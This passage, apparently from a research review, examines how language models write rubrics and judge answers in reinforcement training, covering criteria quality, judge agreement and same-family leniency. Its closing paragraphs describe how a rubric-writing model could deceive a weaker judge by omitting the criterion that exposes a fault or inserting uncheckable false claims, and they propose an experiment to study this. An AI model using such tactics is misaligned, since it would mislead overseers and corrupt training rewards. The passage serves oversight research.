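The poor agreement on biomedical summaries may have little to do with who wrote the criteria. When the models applied human-written criteria, their scores correlated with people's scores at only −0.09 to 0.30 for these summaries, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for conversation. The models seem to have trouble judging biomedical summaries under any criteria, so having a different model write the criteria would not be enough.

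Siro and colleagues conclude that each model has its own "evaluation dialect" and interprets its own criteria better than human ones, but their consistency results give this limited support. They measured consistency by correlating the scores each model gave with and without examples in the prompt. For conversation, the average correlation was 0.68 under the models' own criteria and 0.93 under human criteria. Human criteria also gave slightly higher correlations for instruction following and biomedical summaries. The models' own criteria did better only for news summaries (0.81 against 0.71).

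When the models saw only a description of the task, 67% to 92% of their distinct criteria matched a human criterion. These were general criteria for a whole task, such as coherence, which are easier to anticipate than the specific requirements of each prompt in RubricBench.

### What makes an author useful?

Self-written criteria may have the advantage of fitting the policy's current mistakes. Suppose a strong author writes five sound criteria from the prompt alone, and the policy's answers meet four of them 98% of the time and the fifth 50% of the time. The sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the criteria, where *p* is the share of answers that meet each one, measures how well they separate answers. Here it is 0.33. A weaker author that has read the answers might write just two criteria, each met by half of them. That sum is 0.50, so the shorter rubric separates the answers better even though it covers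 less.

In Guan and colleagues' experiments, letting an untrained model add criteria in response to the policy's current answers helped little. Compared with a fixed rubric, it raised the 8B policy's HealthBench score by 0.6 points, and with 14B models the score stayed almost the same (44.36 and 44.37). *Using Experience Twice* (2026) found a clearer benefit in a simulated shopping task, where criteria based on the policy's latest attempts worked better than criteria the initial policy had written once.

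In *EvoRubrics*, an untrained rubric writer with the same base model as the policy gave better results than fixed external rubrics. The paper attributes this to the writer's criteria suiting the policy's internal representations, but the experiment doesn't test that directly. Having a model of the same size from another family write criteria under the same conditions would show whether the shared base model matters.

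The evidence for training the model that writes the rubrics is more consistent. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, this training raised the share of completed tasks by 2.6 percentage points in the crafting game and 9.2 in the second game. The rubric writer learned from attempts that a program or an outside model had marked as successes or failures. Practice at writing rubrics was not reliably useful by itself, since training the writer without using its rubrics to reward the policy raised success by 3.5 points in the first game but lowered it by 6.3 in the second.

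The comparisons with GPT-4.1 are uneven because the small models that wrote criteria had task-specific training, while GPT-4.1 had only a prompt. In Guan and colleagues' work, the training also used verdicts from a much larger judge. An unrelated model with the same training might do as well as the policy.

A model's general capability seems to matter less than its training, and access to the right information can matter more than either. Using GPT-4.1 to write the criteria helped in the medical experiments, but in Gunjal and colleagues' test, larger Qwen models did little or no better than the smallest one. Providing a reference answer helped more in that test than switching to any other model, perhaps because the answer contains facts that the model would otherwise have to recall.

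Shared blind spots could also explain why it often makes so little difference which model writes the rubric. *RUBAS* (2026) compared rubrics written by GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and a large Qwen3.5 model for judging the safety of AI agents. The three models' rubrics gave broadly similar scores, while a version that people had revised was generally stricter. If the models are all too lenient in the same places, replacing one with another won't help much.

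Combining criteria from several models may still fill some gaps. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a study of search results, found that a judge agreed with people on 79.3% of pairs when it used criteria from several models, compared with 77.7% when it used criteria from one. Removing the criteria that penalise faults had a larger effect, lowering agreement to 72.8%. A developer who uses one model to write criteria might therefore gain more by asking it for likely faults than by adding a second model.

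A stronger model from the same family can be a poor judge even if it writes good criteria. Pombal and colleagues found that most judges were also too lenient towards other models in their own family. On LiveCodeBench, when a program failed a criterion, GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to pass it anyway if the program came from another model in its family as if it came from a model outside the family. Having a different model write the criteria would not remove this bias.

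### When the policy is the strongest model available

A developer training the most capable model available has no stronger model to write the criteria, so they have to come from the model itself, a weaker model or people.

Li and colleagues' experiment is a small-scale example of this, since the 1.7B judge was much weaker than the 8B policy that wrote the criteria. When a criterion contained the expected answer, the judge had to rely on the policy's answer being correct.

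The researchers could still measure progress on benchmarks with known answers. A developer whose model works on problems that no person or other model can solve would have fewer ways to discover that the criteria were wrong. These comparisons also don't show how well a weaker model would write criteria, because every model that wrote them was at least about as capable as the policy. Researchers could test this with little compute by having Qwen3-1.7B write criteria for an 8B policy and comparing the results with those from the policy's own criteria.

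None of these studies gave a rubric-writing model the goal of hiding a fault from the judge, although the models made mistakes and training sometimes rewarded them for easy or irrelevant criteria. A model with that goal could leave out the criterion that would expose the fault, or include a false claim that a weaker judge couldn't check. Its rubrics might otherwise be excellent, so its average scores on the benchmarks used here could look normal.

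An experiment could reward a rubric author for getting answers with a known, hidden fault past a weaker judge. Researchers could then measure how often a second author's rubric, a frozen copy of the original author, or a human reviewer caught the fault. Programming tasks would be a good place to start because hidden tests can identify faulty answers.
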